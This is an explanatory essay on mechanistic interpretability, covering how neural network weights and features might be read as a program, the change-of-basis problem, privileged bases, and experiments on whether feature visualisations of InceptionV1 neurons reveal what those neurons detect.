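# Reading a Neural Network's Features as a Causal Program, and How Far Back to Trace a Detector

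## What are neurons, weights, features and circuits?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes one list of numbers, such as the colour values of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the adjustable numbers by changing them a little at a time, over a large set of examples, until the scores are right most of the time. Training doesn't give the people who ran it an explanation of why the resulting function works.

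Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by studying its internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Some researchers take this description rather literally. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network to a large compiled program and its weights to the machine-level instructions. To judge that comparison, the reader needs a few technical terms, many of which come from work on a single image classifier.

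### Neurons and weights

A network does its arithmetic in layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a humbler thing than its name suggests. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In symbols, neuron *j* has the activation

$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron *i* in the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, and $b_j$ is the constant, which goes by the name of bias. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose that two neurons have activations of 2 and 3, that their weights to a third neuron are 1.5 and −0.5, and that the third neuron's bias is −1. Then

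$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 3 - 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5) = 0.5$$

If the second activation rises from 3 to 5, the total falls to −0.5, so the third neuron's activation is 0. When an activation is well above zero, researchers say the neuron fires.

Training fixes the weights and biases, while the activations vary with the input. A weight of −0.5 therefore has the same direct effect on every photograph: for each unit of activation in the earlier neuron, it subtracts half a unit from the later neuron's total. Whether this changes the later neuron's output depends on the photograph, because ReLU already turns any total below zero into zero. Without ReLU or some other nonlinearity, the whole stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

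### InceptionV1, the network behind the early work

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet, as their entry to that year's ImageNet competition in image recognition. The model takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a score to each of 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. It has 22 layers with weights and uses ReLU throughout. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took nearly all their examples in *Zoom In* from this model. Part of its appeal was its size. According to Distill, the online journal that published the resulting articles as its "Circuits thread", it has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

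The layers of InceptionV1 connect mostly by convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at each position of the previous layer. A snout can appear anywhere in a photograph, and convolution avoids the waste of learning a separate snout detector for every position. In a 5×5 convolution, the link from one neuron to another is a set of 25 weights, one for each relative position. If the top-left weight is positive, the earlier neuron makes the later one fire more when it fires above and to the left of it, and if the weight is negative, it makes the later one fire less. Because the same weights serve every position, researchers count all the copies as one neuron. Layer 4b, near the middle of the network, outputs 512 numbers at each position of a 14×14 grid, and researchers count these 100,352 numbers as 512 neurons.

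The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the input image that can affect its activation. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a neuron in layer *L*:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the grid of weights in layer *l* and $s_i$ is the stride of layer *i*, the number of positions the grid moves at each step. Pooling layers, which shrink the image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, also count as layers. With the grid sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list, the formula gives a receptive field 7 pixels wide for the first layer of InceptionV1, 19 after the third convolution and 91 for layer 3b. For layer 4b, along the widest path, it gives 235 pixels, which is wider than the image. So a neuron in the first layer can only respond to something tiny, but by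 the middle of the network the size of the receptive field puts almost no limit on what a neuron can respond to.

What the neurons respond to changes along the way as well. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), by the *Zoom In* team, sorts the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. The first layer has mostly edge and colour-contrast detectors. Lines and very small curves appear by the third layer, small circles and eyes in the fourth, and crude detectors for very small heads in the fifth. The team warns that many of its families are categories of convenience, and that some neurons got only a few minutes of attention. In a talk of the same year, Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, put the number of neurons that the group understood "quite well" at about 3,000 of the 10,000, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. (A CNN is a convolutional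 neural network.)

### Features, detectors and labels

The word "feature" has no agreed definition. In practice it refers to either a single neuron or a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, such as 0.6 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.8 times the second's. It makes sense to include directions because neurons in the next layer compute weighted sums, so they can respond to a combination of neurons as easily as to a single one.

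It is hard to define which directions count as features. *Zoom In* calls a feature any function that assigns one number to each input image, and a "meaningful feature" one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, objects that the first definition makes an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat" as good a feature as "car", and that the second excludes anything the network has learned that people do not understand. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a layer's activations decompose, but admits that this is fuzzier. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found satisfying formal definitions elusive. A workable convention is to use "feature" for any neuron or direction that a researcher treats as one unit of meaning, though the researcher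 may be wrong to do so.

A detector is a feature that someone claims responds to one nameable property of the input, such as a curve or a dog head. Its label is the description a researcher attaches to it. Labels can be words, but in the work on InceptionV1 they are often feature visualisations, which are images optimised to make the feature fire strongly. The *Overview* compares such an image to a variable name in a program, which is easier to remember than an index number, and says the image is not meant to capture everything the neuron does. The label plays no part in the network's arithmetic, so labelling a whisker detector "cat" would make the researcher's explanation less accurate without changing how the network classifies images.

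### Circuits, and neurons that resist a label

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that join them. It is small enough to study, often with fewer than a dozen features, though the definition sets no upper limit. One circuit in *Zoom In* ends at a car detector in layer 4c. This neuron has positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its 5×5 window and from car-window detectors at the top, roughly where those parts appear on a car. Upstream means nearer the input and downstream means nearer the output, so the wheel detectors are upstream of the car detector. When features are directions rather than single neurons, the weight between an upstream direction *u* and a downstream direction *v* is the single number $v^{T}Wu$, where *W* is the matrix of neuron-to-neuron weights.

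Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, neuron 55 in layer 4e of the image classifier InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). Researchers try to undo this by fitting a learned dictionary to the network's activations. The dictionary is a set of features larger than the number of neurons, with only a few active at once. The main kinds are sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's activations from those few features, and transcoders, which learn to reproduce the next layer's activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the model's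 early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the family known from single neurons. It also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

### How a transformer differs

Large language models use another design, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the outline of it that most later interpretability work relies on. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total. Each layer takes its input from the residual streams and adds its output back to them. Two types of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from the streams of earlier tokens to the stream of the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time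 and contain neurons much like those in the formula above, with a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the stream into a score for every token that might come next.

A transformer layer's upstream inputs can therefore come from any earlier layer, whereas in the InceptionV1 circuits each layer takes its input from the layer just before it. A transformer's second layer, for example, can write something into the stream that the thirtieth reads directly. Researchers measure such a link by multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix, and they call the result a virtual weight. The stream also has no neurons of its own. No nonlinearity acts on its separate coordinates, and one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get the same model. Features in the stream therefore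 have to be directions, which researchers must find.

### Interventions

Researchers can change one number in a network and run the network again, an option that people who study brains mostly lack. An intervention sets an activation or a weight to a chosen value to see what changes. Ablation is an intervention that removes something, typically by setting it to zero. Patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input.

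In the small example above, ablating the second neuron (from 3 to 0) raises the third neuron's activation from 0.5 to 2, which confirms that the second inhibits the third. Patching a value of 5 from another input into the second neuron lowers the third's activation to 0. Olah reports that when he and his colleagues ablated a neuron in InceptionV1 that they had labelled as a detector of right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that face right. In work on causal abstraction, later researchers have tried to define precisely when such results show that a network matches a simpler causal model.

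### The two questions

In the same talk, Olah uses neuron 409 of layer 4b as his example. It fires for pictures of dogs, and the proposed label is "dog head". Olah asks how anyone knows that it isn't a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads.

Suppose a researcher looks upstream and finds strong positive weights from neurons labelled "snout", "eye" and "fur", in roughly the arrangement that a dog's face would require. That looks like a line of code that detects a dog head wherever there is a snout with eyes above it and fur around them. The first question is whether all of a network's weights and labels together amount to a program that a person could read and use to predict what the network will do. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls this possibility an "ambitious hope".

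The second question is how much one has to know about earlier layers before trusting the label on neuron 409. It arises because the line itself contains labels. The line supports "dog head" only if the snout neuron detects snouts, and the evidence for that may include weights from still earlier neurons, which have labels of their own.

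## In what sense are the weights a program and the features its variables?

In his 2020 talk, Olah explains what it would mean to reverse engineer a network by showing a listing in which every line is unfinished: `is_line = ???`, `is_curve = ???`, `is_dog = ???` and so on, ending with `is_car = ???`. The variables have names, and the researcher's job is to fill in the right-hand sides. He and his colleagues defended this picture in several texts between 2020 and 2022. Put together, their argument goes roughly like this:

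1. The weights are a finite description of everything the network computes, so someone who could read them would know how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so nobody can understand the weight without knowing what both activations represent.
3. A layer's activations divide into units that people can understand one at a time.
4. Researchers should therefore work out what the units represent, and then read the weights between them as code.

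This reasoning has some merit, but much of it depends on the claim that activations divide neatly into units. The analogy with programs supports that claim less well than it supports the rest.

### Too many inputs to test

The obvious way to find out what a function does is to try it on some inputs. InceptionV1 takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers as input. If each number can have 256 values, there are about $10^{362{,}500}$ possible images. This count grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

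Most of those images are noise, but Olah argues in his 2022 essay that even the realistic ones vary in far too many ways, because an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side. He writes that he was once quite invested in considering only realistic images. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he raises the practical version of this worry, that tests cover only the cases that are in the dataset or that someone thought to check.

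Programmers face the same problem, but they can usually understand a program by reading its code. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, yet one line of code is enough to understand it. The code is a short description of the function's behaviour on all those inputs, and Olah proposes that a network's weights could play the same role. He mentions two other ways around the curse of dimensionality, studying toy networks with few inputs and studying a network's behaviour close to a single input, but neither explains everything a large network does.

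The argument shows that a finite description exists, but not that people can understand it. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. With *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a set of models trained on small algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and biases). The largest would fit on a few sheets of paper, but according to *AlgZoo*, the field is not close to being able to fully understand these models.

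### Neurons first, then weights

The essay of 2022 sets out the analogy as a table of parallels:

| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state or memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |

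A binary is the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from a programmer's code. The weights are a program only together with the network's architecture, which corresponds to the processor. The same weights would compute a different function in a different architecture, just as the same bytes do different things on different chips. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah also describes a circuit as a partial program that builds later features out of earlier ones.

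The weights, which are the program's instructions, are easy to obtain. *Visualizing Weights* contrasts this with neuroscience, where researchers work hard to map which neurons connect to which and would still not know how strongly each connection excites or inhibits. People who study artificial networks have all of this information from the start, but they have difficulty knowing what the instructions operate on.

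The first layer is the exception because its inputs are pixel values, whose meanings we already know. Olah describes its weights as "contextualized automatically". A first-layer neuron in InceptionV1 has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights covering a 7×7 patch of the image, and each weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of a pixel at a known position. If all the weights on the left half of the patch are positive and all those on the right half are negative, we can tell from the weights alone that the neuron fires at vertical edges that are bright on the left and dark on the right.

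A weight of 0.8 from neuron 88 of one middle layer to neuron 12 of the next tells us that neuron 88 excites neuron 12, but we can't interpret it further without knowing what the two neurons respond to. *Visualizing Weights* calls this the challenge of contextualization. Olah thinks this is why papers often show pictures of first-layer weights but almost never of any others. The last layer may be another exception, since its outputs are named classes. The article also deals with links that pass through intermediate layers and with the number of weights, since a single neuron with a 5×5 window onto 512 channels would have 12,800.

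The work described in the 2020 talk therefore starts with correctly understanding all the neurons, then moves to the weights that connect them. For the first step, the researchers rely on feature visualisations, which serve as their variable names. Someone taking apart an ordinary binary has to invent names for the values in the registers, the small slots where a processor keeps the numbers it is working on. Feature visualisations, by contrast, are generated automatically, which *Visualizing Weights* describes as an advantage. Showing that a visualisation is a reliable name requires separate evidence.

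### A car detector with two inputs

A made-up unit shows what the second step is supposed to deliver. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\cdot\text{window\_above} + 2\cdot\text{wheel\_below} - 3)$$

If both parts are fully present, the result is ReLU(2 + 2 − 3) = 1. If only one is present, it is ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, and if neither is, it is also 0. So the line can be read as "car = window above AND wheel below". If the bias were −1 instead of −3, either part alone would give 1, and the AND would become an OR.

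The unit computes an AND only roughly. It fires only when its two inputs add up to more than 1.5, so it doesn't fire for a fairly clear window and a fairly clear wheel at 0.7 each. Interpreting it as an AND also depends on the inputs staying below 1. If window_above could reach 2, a window alone would give ReLU(4 − 3) = 1. ReLU sets no upper limit on an activation, so anyone who finds these weights in a real network has to check what values the upstream neurons take before calling the unit an AND.

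Suppose next that the label on one input is wrong, and that "wheel_below" really responds to any circle. For a picture of a shop window with a round café table beneath it, both inputs are 1 and the unit outputs 1, but a person relying on the line of code would have predicted 0. After the mistake is discovered, the weights are still 2 and 2, the bias is still −3, and every activation is the same. The reading was false from the start, and an accurate one would be "window above circle", so the output's name was wrong too.

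Testing on photographs of traffic might never reveal that a feature labeled "wheel" responds to circles, since nearly every circle beneath a car window is a wheel. On those images, "wheel" and "circle" predict the same activations, so the "wheel" label would seem better supported as the test set grew.

### The names come from the interpreter

One can separate what the weights contribute from what the labels contribute by writing the line with arbitrary names:

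$$n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2n_1 + 2n_2 - 3)$$

It still follows that $n_3$ fires only when $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both high, but nothing follows about cars. The network contains the instructions but not the names, which come from whoever is interpreting it.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who gave AI researchers this warning in 1976. He complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", which he called wishful mnemonics. He said a programmer should instead call the main loop "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells his example of a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073.

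McDermott's warning applies less strongly to a trained network. He was criticizing symbols that had only an English name to give them meaning, whereas a neuron responds to images, and researchers can compare those responses with its label. But until someone makes that comparison, "wheel" is still a hypothesis about $n_2$, however convincing the word makes the line of code look.

### A binary without source code

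Ordinary compiled programs lack variable names, as neural networks do. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (2025) notes that compilation discards variables along with their names and types, so no deterministic procedure can fully reverse it. Decompilers, which turn a binary back into readable code, do recover some of this information. *Decaf* (2026) credits more than thirty years of research with showing that program analysis can at least partially reconstruct a program's variables, types and functions.

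Unlike a compiled program, a trained network never had source code. People who build decompilers with machine learning can train and check them on pairs of binaries and sources. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training turns an objective directly into parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Someone interpreting a trained network can test predictions, but can't look up whether a variable was meant to be "wheel" or "circle", because no programmer wrote the network.

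In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two language models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the weights of game-playing networks directly, without training them, so these networks had an original program. Each model then received a network's weights and architecture, the game's rules and source code, and the meaning of the network's inputs and outputs, and had to recover the strategy without running the network. The paper concludes that a network written this way can be read back into the program behind it.

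The two networks differ as the toy car unit suggests they would. Astra's decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, so the recovered program matches the network even on board positions that could never occur. Opus 5.5 used weights of ±3, and its units translate exactly into rules only for possible games.

So weights can literally be a compiled program. This is weak evidence about trained networks, which look rather different. The written networks use only 4% and 6% of their weights. A network that learned the game by trial and error uses nearly all of its weights, and their median size is 0.08, compared with 10 and 30 for the written networks.

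### What a variable means, and where it ends

In the two-step method, researchers try to understand the neurons before the weights. Olah's essay makes this order look less clean. He writes that a statement like `y = x + 5` is meaningless until one knows what x and y are, but that their meaning ultimately comes from how operations elsewhere in the program use them.

The line `y = x - 32` is not enough on its own to tell what x is. If a later line multiplies y by 5/9, then x is almost certainly a temperature in Fahrenheit. We learn what the variables mean mostly from how y is used, rather than from how it is assigned.

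The same goes for the circle neuron. If its only strong downstream weights lead to detectors for cars, bicycles and tractors, the rest of the network uses it as evidence of wheels. If it also has strong weights to detectors for clocks and dinner plates, the network uses it as evidence of circles in general. "Circle detector" is the right label in both cases, because it describes what makes the neuron fire. To find out what the neuron is for, one has to look at the weights leaving it, which means doing part of the second step to finish the first.

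A reverse engineer also has to decide where each variable starts and ends before asking what it means, because the memory a program acts on doesn't come divided into variables. Four bytes with the values 65, 66, 67 and 68 could be the text "ABCD" or, with the most significant byte first, the single whole number 1,094,861,636. Only the instructions that use the bytes determine which.

Olah thinks understanding would be impossible without this division. Some colleagues thought modularity, the separation of a program into self-contained parts, mattered more. He answers that a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but one whose memory didn't break down into coherent variables would be terrifying. For a network, he needs a way to divide a layer's activations that isn't just the researcher's preference.

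### The change-of-basis objection

In part of a network with no nonlinearity, the weights don't determine such a division. Suppose that one stage computes *h* = *Wx* and the next computes *y* = *Vh*. Choose any invertible matrix *M*, meaning one that another matrix, $M^{-1}$, can undo. Replace *W* with *MW* and *V* with $VM^{-1}$. The output is

$$VM^{-1}MWx = VWx$$

which is what it was before, for every input. All the weights may have changed, and so has every value stored in the middle. Mathematicians call this a change of basis, a basis being a choice of axes along which to measure.

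The readings change along with the weights. Imagine that a linear stage stores the window value *w* and the wheel value *c* and passes them to the car unit. Now let it store the sum *p* = *w* + *c* and the difference *q* = *w* − *c* instead. Since 2*w* + 2*c* = 2*p*, the car unit becomes

$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2p + 0q - 3)$$

and gives the same answer for every photograph. In the original version a reader finds a window variable and a wheel variable joined by AND. In the new one a reader finds a single variable, the total amount of car parts, compared with a threshold, and another variable that the car unit ignores. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. So if the features are the variables, it seems that the researcher has chosen them.

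The trick fails when a ReLU acts on each stored value separately. Suppose *w* = ReLU($z_1$) and *c* = ReLU($z_2$), and we replace $z_1$ and $z_2$ with their sum and difference before applying ReLU. A photograph with neither part might have $z_1$ = −1 and $z_2$ = −1, which gives ReLU(−2) = 0 for the sum and ReLU(0) = 0 for the difference. One with a wheel and no window might have $z_1$ = −2 and $z_2$ = 1, which gives ReLU(−1) = 0 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The original values of (*w*, *c*) were (0, 0) and (0, 1), but the mixed values are (0, 0) for both photographs, so no later weights can recover whether there is a wheel.

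Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out in general which changes survive. For an activation function σ they look for every invertible matrix *A* that has a partner *B* such that

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z)$$

for all *z*, because the next layer's weights can then absorb $B^{-1}$. If σ does nothing, every invertible matrix qualifies. If σ is ReLU, the only ones that qualify reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

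Reordering and rescaling are mostly harmless. Reordering is like listing a program's variables in a different order, and rescaling is like switching from metres to centimetres. If we double everything that feeds the wheel neuron, so that its activation runs from 0 to 2, and halve its outgoing weight from 2 to 1, the car unit behaves as before. But we can learn little from the size of a single weight without knowing the scale of the activation it multiplies.

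Reordering and rescaling are not always the only weight changes that preserve a network's function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that almost every ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input and every hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings for which the function fixes the weights up to these two changes. They also construct networks that have no removable neurons but whose weights can still vary continuously in other ways without affecting the output. Their theorem doesn't establish whether the function fixes a particular trained network's weights up to reordering and rescaling.

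### Do neurons mark the natural variables?

Olah replies that activation functions make some directions special. Processors have operations that act on bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep related information in one byte rather than scatter its bits across memory. Similarly, he argues, an activation function that acts on each neuron separately encourages features to line up with neurons. He and his colleagues call a set of axes favored in this way a privileged basis.

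Godfrey and colleagues found some support for this. Earlier work had shown that individual neurons match human concepts more often than random combinations of neurons do. If ReLU is the reason, the advantage should disappear in layers without it. Godfrey's team rotated the axes in several image classifiers and counted how many of the resulting units still matched a concept. In layers without an activation function, mixtures of neurons were no less interpretable than individual neurons.

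The reply therefore applies only to layers with the right kind of function, which excludes the residual stream of a transformer. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed by experiment that the stream can be rotated. They made a language model's normalisation step independent of the choice of axes and found that a random rotation barely changed the loss, the measure of prediction error.

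The stream has special axes anyway. In an ordinary model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, the team found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values, which shouldn't happen if all directions were alike. They ruled out numerical rounding and the normalisation step as causes, and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each coordinate separately. Models trained with rotations built in performed just as well. An axis can therefore stand out because of how the training algorithm works, so standing out is no evidence that the axis holds a variable.

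Even where ReLU acts, a privileged basis only makes it reasonable to ask whether neurons are the variables. Elhage and colleagues write in their work on superposition that activation functions may encourage features to align with neurons but don't guarantee it. Brown, Vyas and Bansal report in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that networks trained from different random starting points don't settle on the same basis, even when they are very wide. Olah acknowledges in his essay that polysemantic neurons don't fit the scheme. For example, InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron isn't one variable, even though it lies on an axis that ReLU singles out.

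## What does a picture of a feature prove about what a neuron detects?

Even a neuron that holds a single variable needs a label, and in InceptionV1 that label usually comes from a feature visualisation. The researchers who make these pictures claim that the pictures show what causes a neuron to fire, not just what tends to be in a photograph when it fires. If that's right, a feature visualisation is much better evidence for a label than a collection of photographs.

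### From noise to a picture

Feature visualisation leaves the trained weights alone and changes the image. It starts from an image *x* of random noise and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation *a*, a list of numbers giving, for each pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. It then moves all the pixel values a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

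$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t)$$

Here η is the step size. Suppose the gradient is +2 for one pixel value and −1 for another. With η = 0.01, the first value goes up by 0.02, the second goes down by 0.01, and the activation rises by about 2 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.05.

According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), the Distill article whose method most later studies test, optimising an image only to excite a neuron produces noise and meaningless fine patterns that nevertheless excite the network strongly. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, which pushes the image towards something more natural. Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also legitimate edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each optimisation step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can grow. Researchers can also train a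 second model on real photographs and search only among images that model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the neuron and what came from the second model.

### What the picture establishes

Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualisation establishes a causal link because "everything in the resulting image was added to cause the neuron to fire more". The optimiser starts from noise, so it has to build everything in the picture. Photographs that excite a dog detector don't establish this link, because they may also contain grass, collars and sofas.

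The claim is a little too strong, since the regulariser shapes the image too. *Feature Visualization* also describes a technique that generates several pictures at once and favours differences between them, and warns that it can cause unrelated details, such as eyes, to appear. Even without such artefacts, a picture shows only that one particular input is enough to make the neuron fire strongly. It doesn't show that the neuron needs everything in the picture, that the same things explain its firing on ordinary photographs, or that no other input would make it fire strongly.

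Two invented neurons make the gap clearer. Their inputs all lie between 0 and 1:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(3\cdot\text{snout} + \text{eyes} + \text{fur} - 1)$$

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{snout} + \text{eyes} + \text{fur} - 2)$$

*A* and *B* both reach their maximum when all three parts are fully present (4 for *A* and 1 for *B*), so a perfect optimiser could produce the same picture for both, a furry face with eyes and a snout. But for a snout alone, *A* gives 2, half its maximum, while *B* gives 0, because *A* is mostly a snout detector and *B* needs nearly the whole face. Likewise, if a neuron reached 4 for dog faces and 3 for car bonnets, a picture of its maximum would show only a dog.

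Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a general version of this. They assume that a visualisation provides the exact inputs at which a function *f* is highest and lowest, along with the values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, which is more than real visualisations deliver. Someone who ignored the pictures and guessed the midpoint for every new input would never be wrong by more than

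$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

According to the theorem, no way of using the pictures guarantees anything better. For any prediction method and any *f*, some other function has the same highest and lowest points, and the method's worst error on it is at least that large. This holds even if we know that *f* is a neural network, or that it consists of linear pieces, as a ReLU network does. The pictures also don't guarantee that anyone can tell whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Of the kinds of function Geirhos and colleagues considered, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single number allow reliable prediction in every sense they tested.

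This result is about the worst case. The pictures may still be quite informative about the networks people actually train, but only experiments can establish whether they are.

### Dog head, snout or fur?

Dataset examples, the photographs that make a neuron fire, aren't enough to determine what neuron 409 of layer 4b detects, because a photograph of a dog's head usually also shows a snout and fur. Olah adds the feature visualisation and concludes that the neuron responds to "a combination of snout, eyes and fur in a global structure", which is more like a dog head than a snout or fur alone.

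This is decent evidence against a detector of fur alone or snouts alone, since the optimiser would gain nothing by adding eyes if they didn't affect the neuron's activation. But the neuron could still resemble *A*, with most of its activation coming from the snout.

A neuron one layer earlier gives another reason to be cautious about these pictures. In *Feature Visualization*, the first picture of unit 143 in layer 4a has eyes and downward-curving edges, and looks like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several different pictures, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were similar enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

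A better test of neuron 409 would use images that separate the three explanations, such as a snout without eyes, a patch of head fur with no face, and a face with its parts in the wrong places. A snout detector should fire for the first and a fur detector for the second, while a strict dog-head detector should respond weakly to all three. Olah and colleagues suggest a similar test for another dog-head neuron, using a 3D model to render heads from many angles, but they note that such tests take a lot of effort for high-level features.

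### Drawing and rotating curves

Olah's team spent months on the ten curve detectors in layer 3b, and studied neuron 379 most closely. Its feature visualisation shows a curve, but many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks, so photographs alone might suggest a clock detector. To test this, the team drew artificial curves of different radii and orientations, which is much easier than drawing dogs. Simple drawings with no clock in them produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs. The drawings that activated it most had about the same orientation and curvature as the visualisation. Sharp angles activated it less, but the activation increased as the team rounded off the corner.

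They also rotated photographs that made a detector fire. Its response faded on either side of a preferred orientation, and as it did, the detector for the next orientation began to respond. A graph of response against orientation is called a tuning curve, a tool borrowed from neuroscience. We'd expect this pattern from a family of neurons that detect one shape at different angles, but not from ten neurons that detect different objects.

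The evidence is less clear when the neuron fires weakly. Without seeing the activations, one member of the team sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. Activation separated the groups well, and nearly all the strongest responses were to curves. But strong responses are rare. When the team weighted images by how much they contribute to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The team attributes the rest to noise and labelling errors, since many of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain faint curves. That may well be right, but a sceptic could say that curve detection accounts for only a little over half of the neuron's output.

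The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which nobody could have guessed from the visualisation. Photographs were more useful for neuron 406 in the next layer. It looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles until the team noticed that it fired for the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

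If a picture explains a neuron, people who have seen the picture should be able to predict what the neuron will do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a neuron and then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate it. To make the task as easy as they could, the researchers picked one photograph from those that activated the neuron most and the other from those that activated it least.

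In the first experiment, with ten participants, people who saw feature visualisations chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With natural photographs as references, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered faster and more confidently. When a second experiment allowed only one reference image, the scores fell to 65% with visualisations and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

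So the pictures do carry information about real networks, despite the worst-case theorem. The advantage of photographs is harder to interpret. If the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly all happen to have grass in them, the grass helps people pick out another such photograph, even if it has no effect on the neuron. Feature visualisation is supposed to be better at separating causes from such coincidences, but this task doesn't test that.

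In a follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly excite a neuron and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square. They made two versions of each photograph, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one with the square where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which version the neuron would respond to more. For example, someone who knows that a neuron responds to dog heads should choose the version with the head still visible.

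The researchers recruited 323 people online. Those who saw feature visualisations were right about 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those with no reference images. Natural photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and visualisations all gave 66% or 67%. A simple rule that ignores the neuron, choosing the version where the square hides the less varied part of the photograph, scored 63%. Two of the researchers who designed the task did only slightly better than the recruits.

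A fixed square is crude because it may cover only part of what matters, or much that doesn't. Performance also varied a lot between neurons. But knowing the causes should have helped with this task, and the supposedly causal pictures were no more useful than ordinary photographs.

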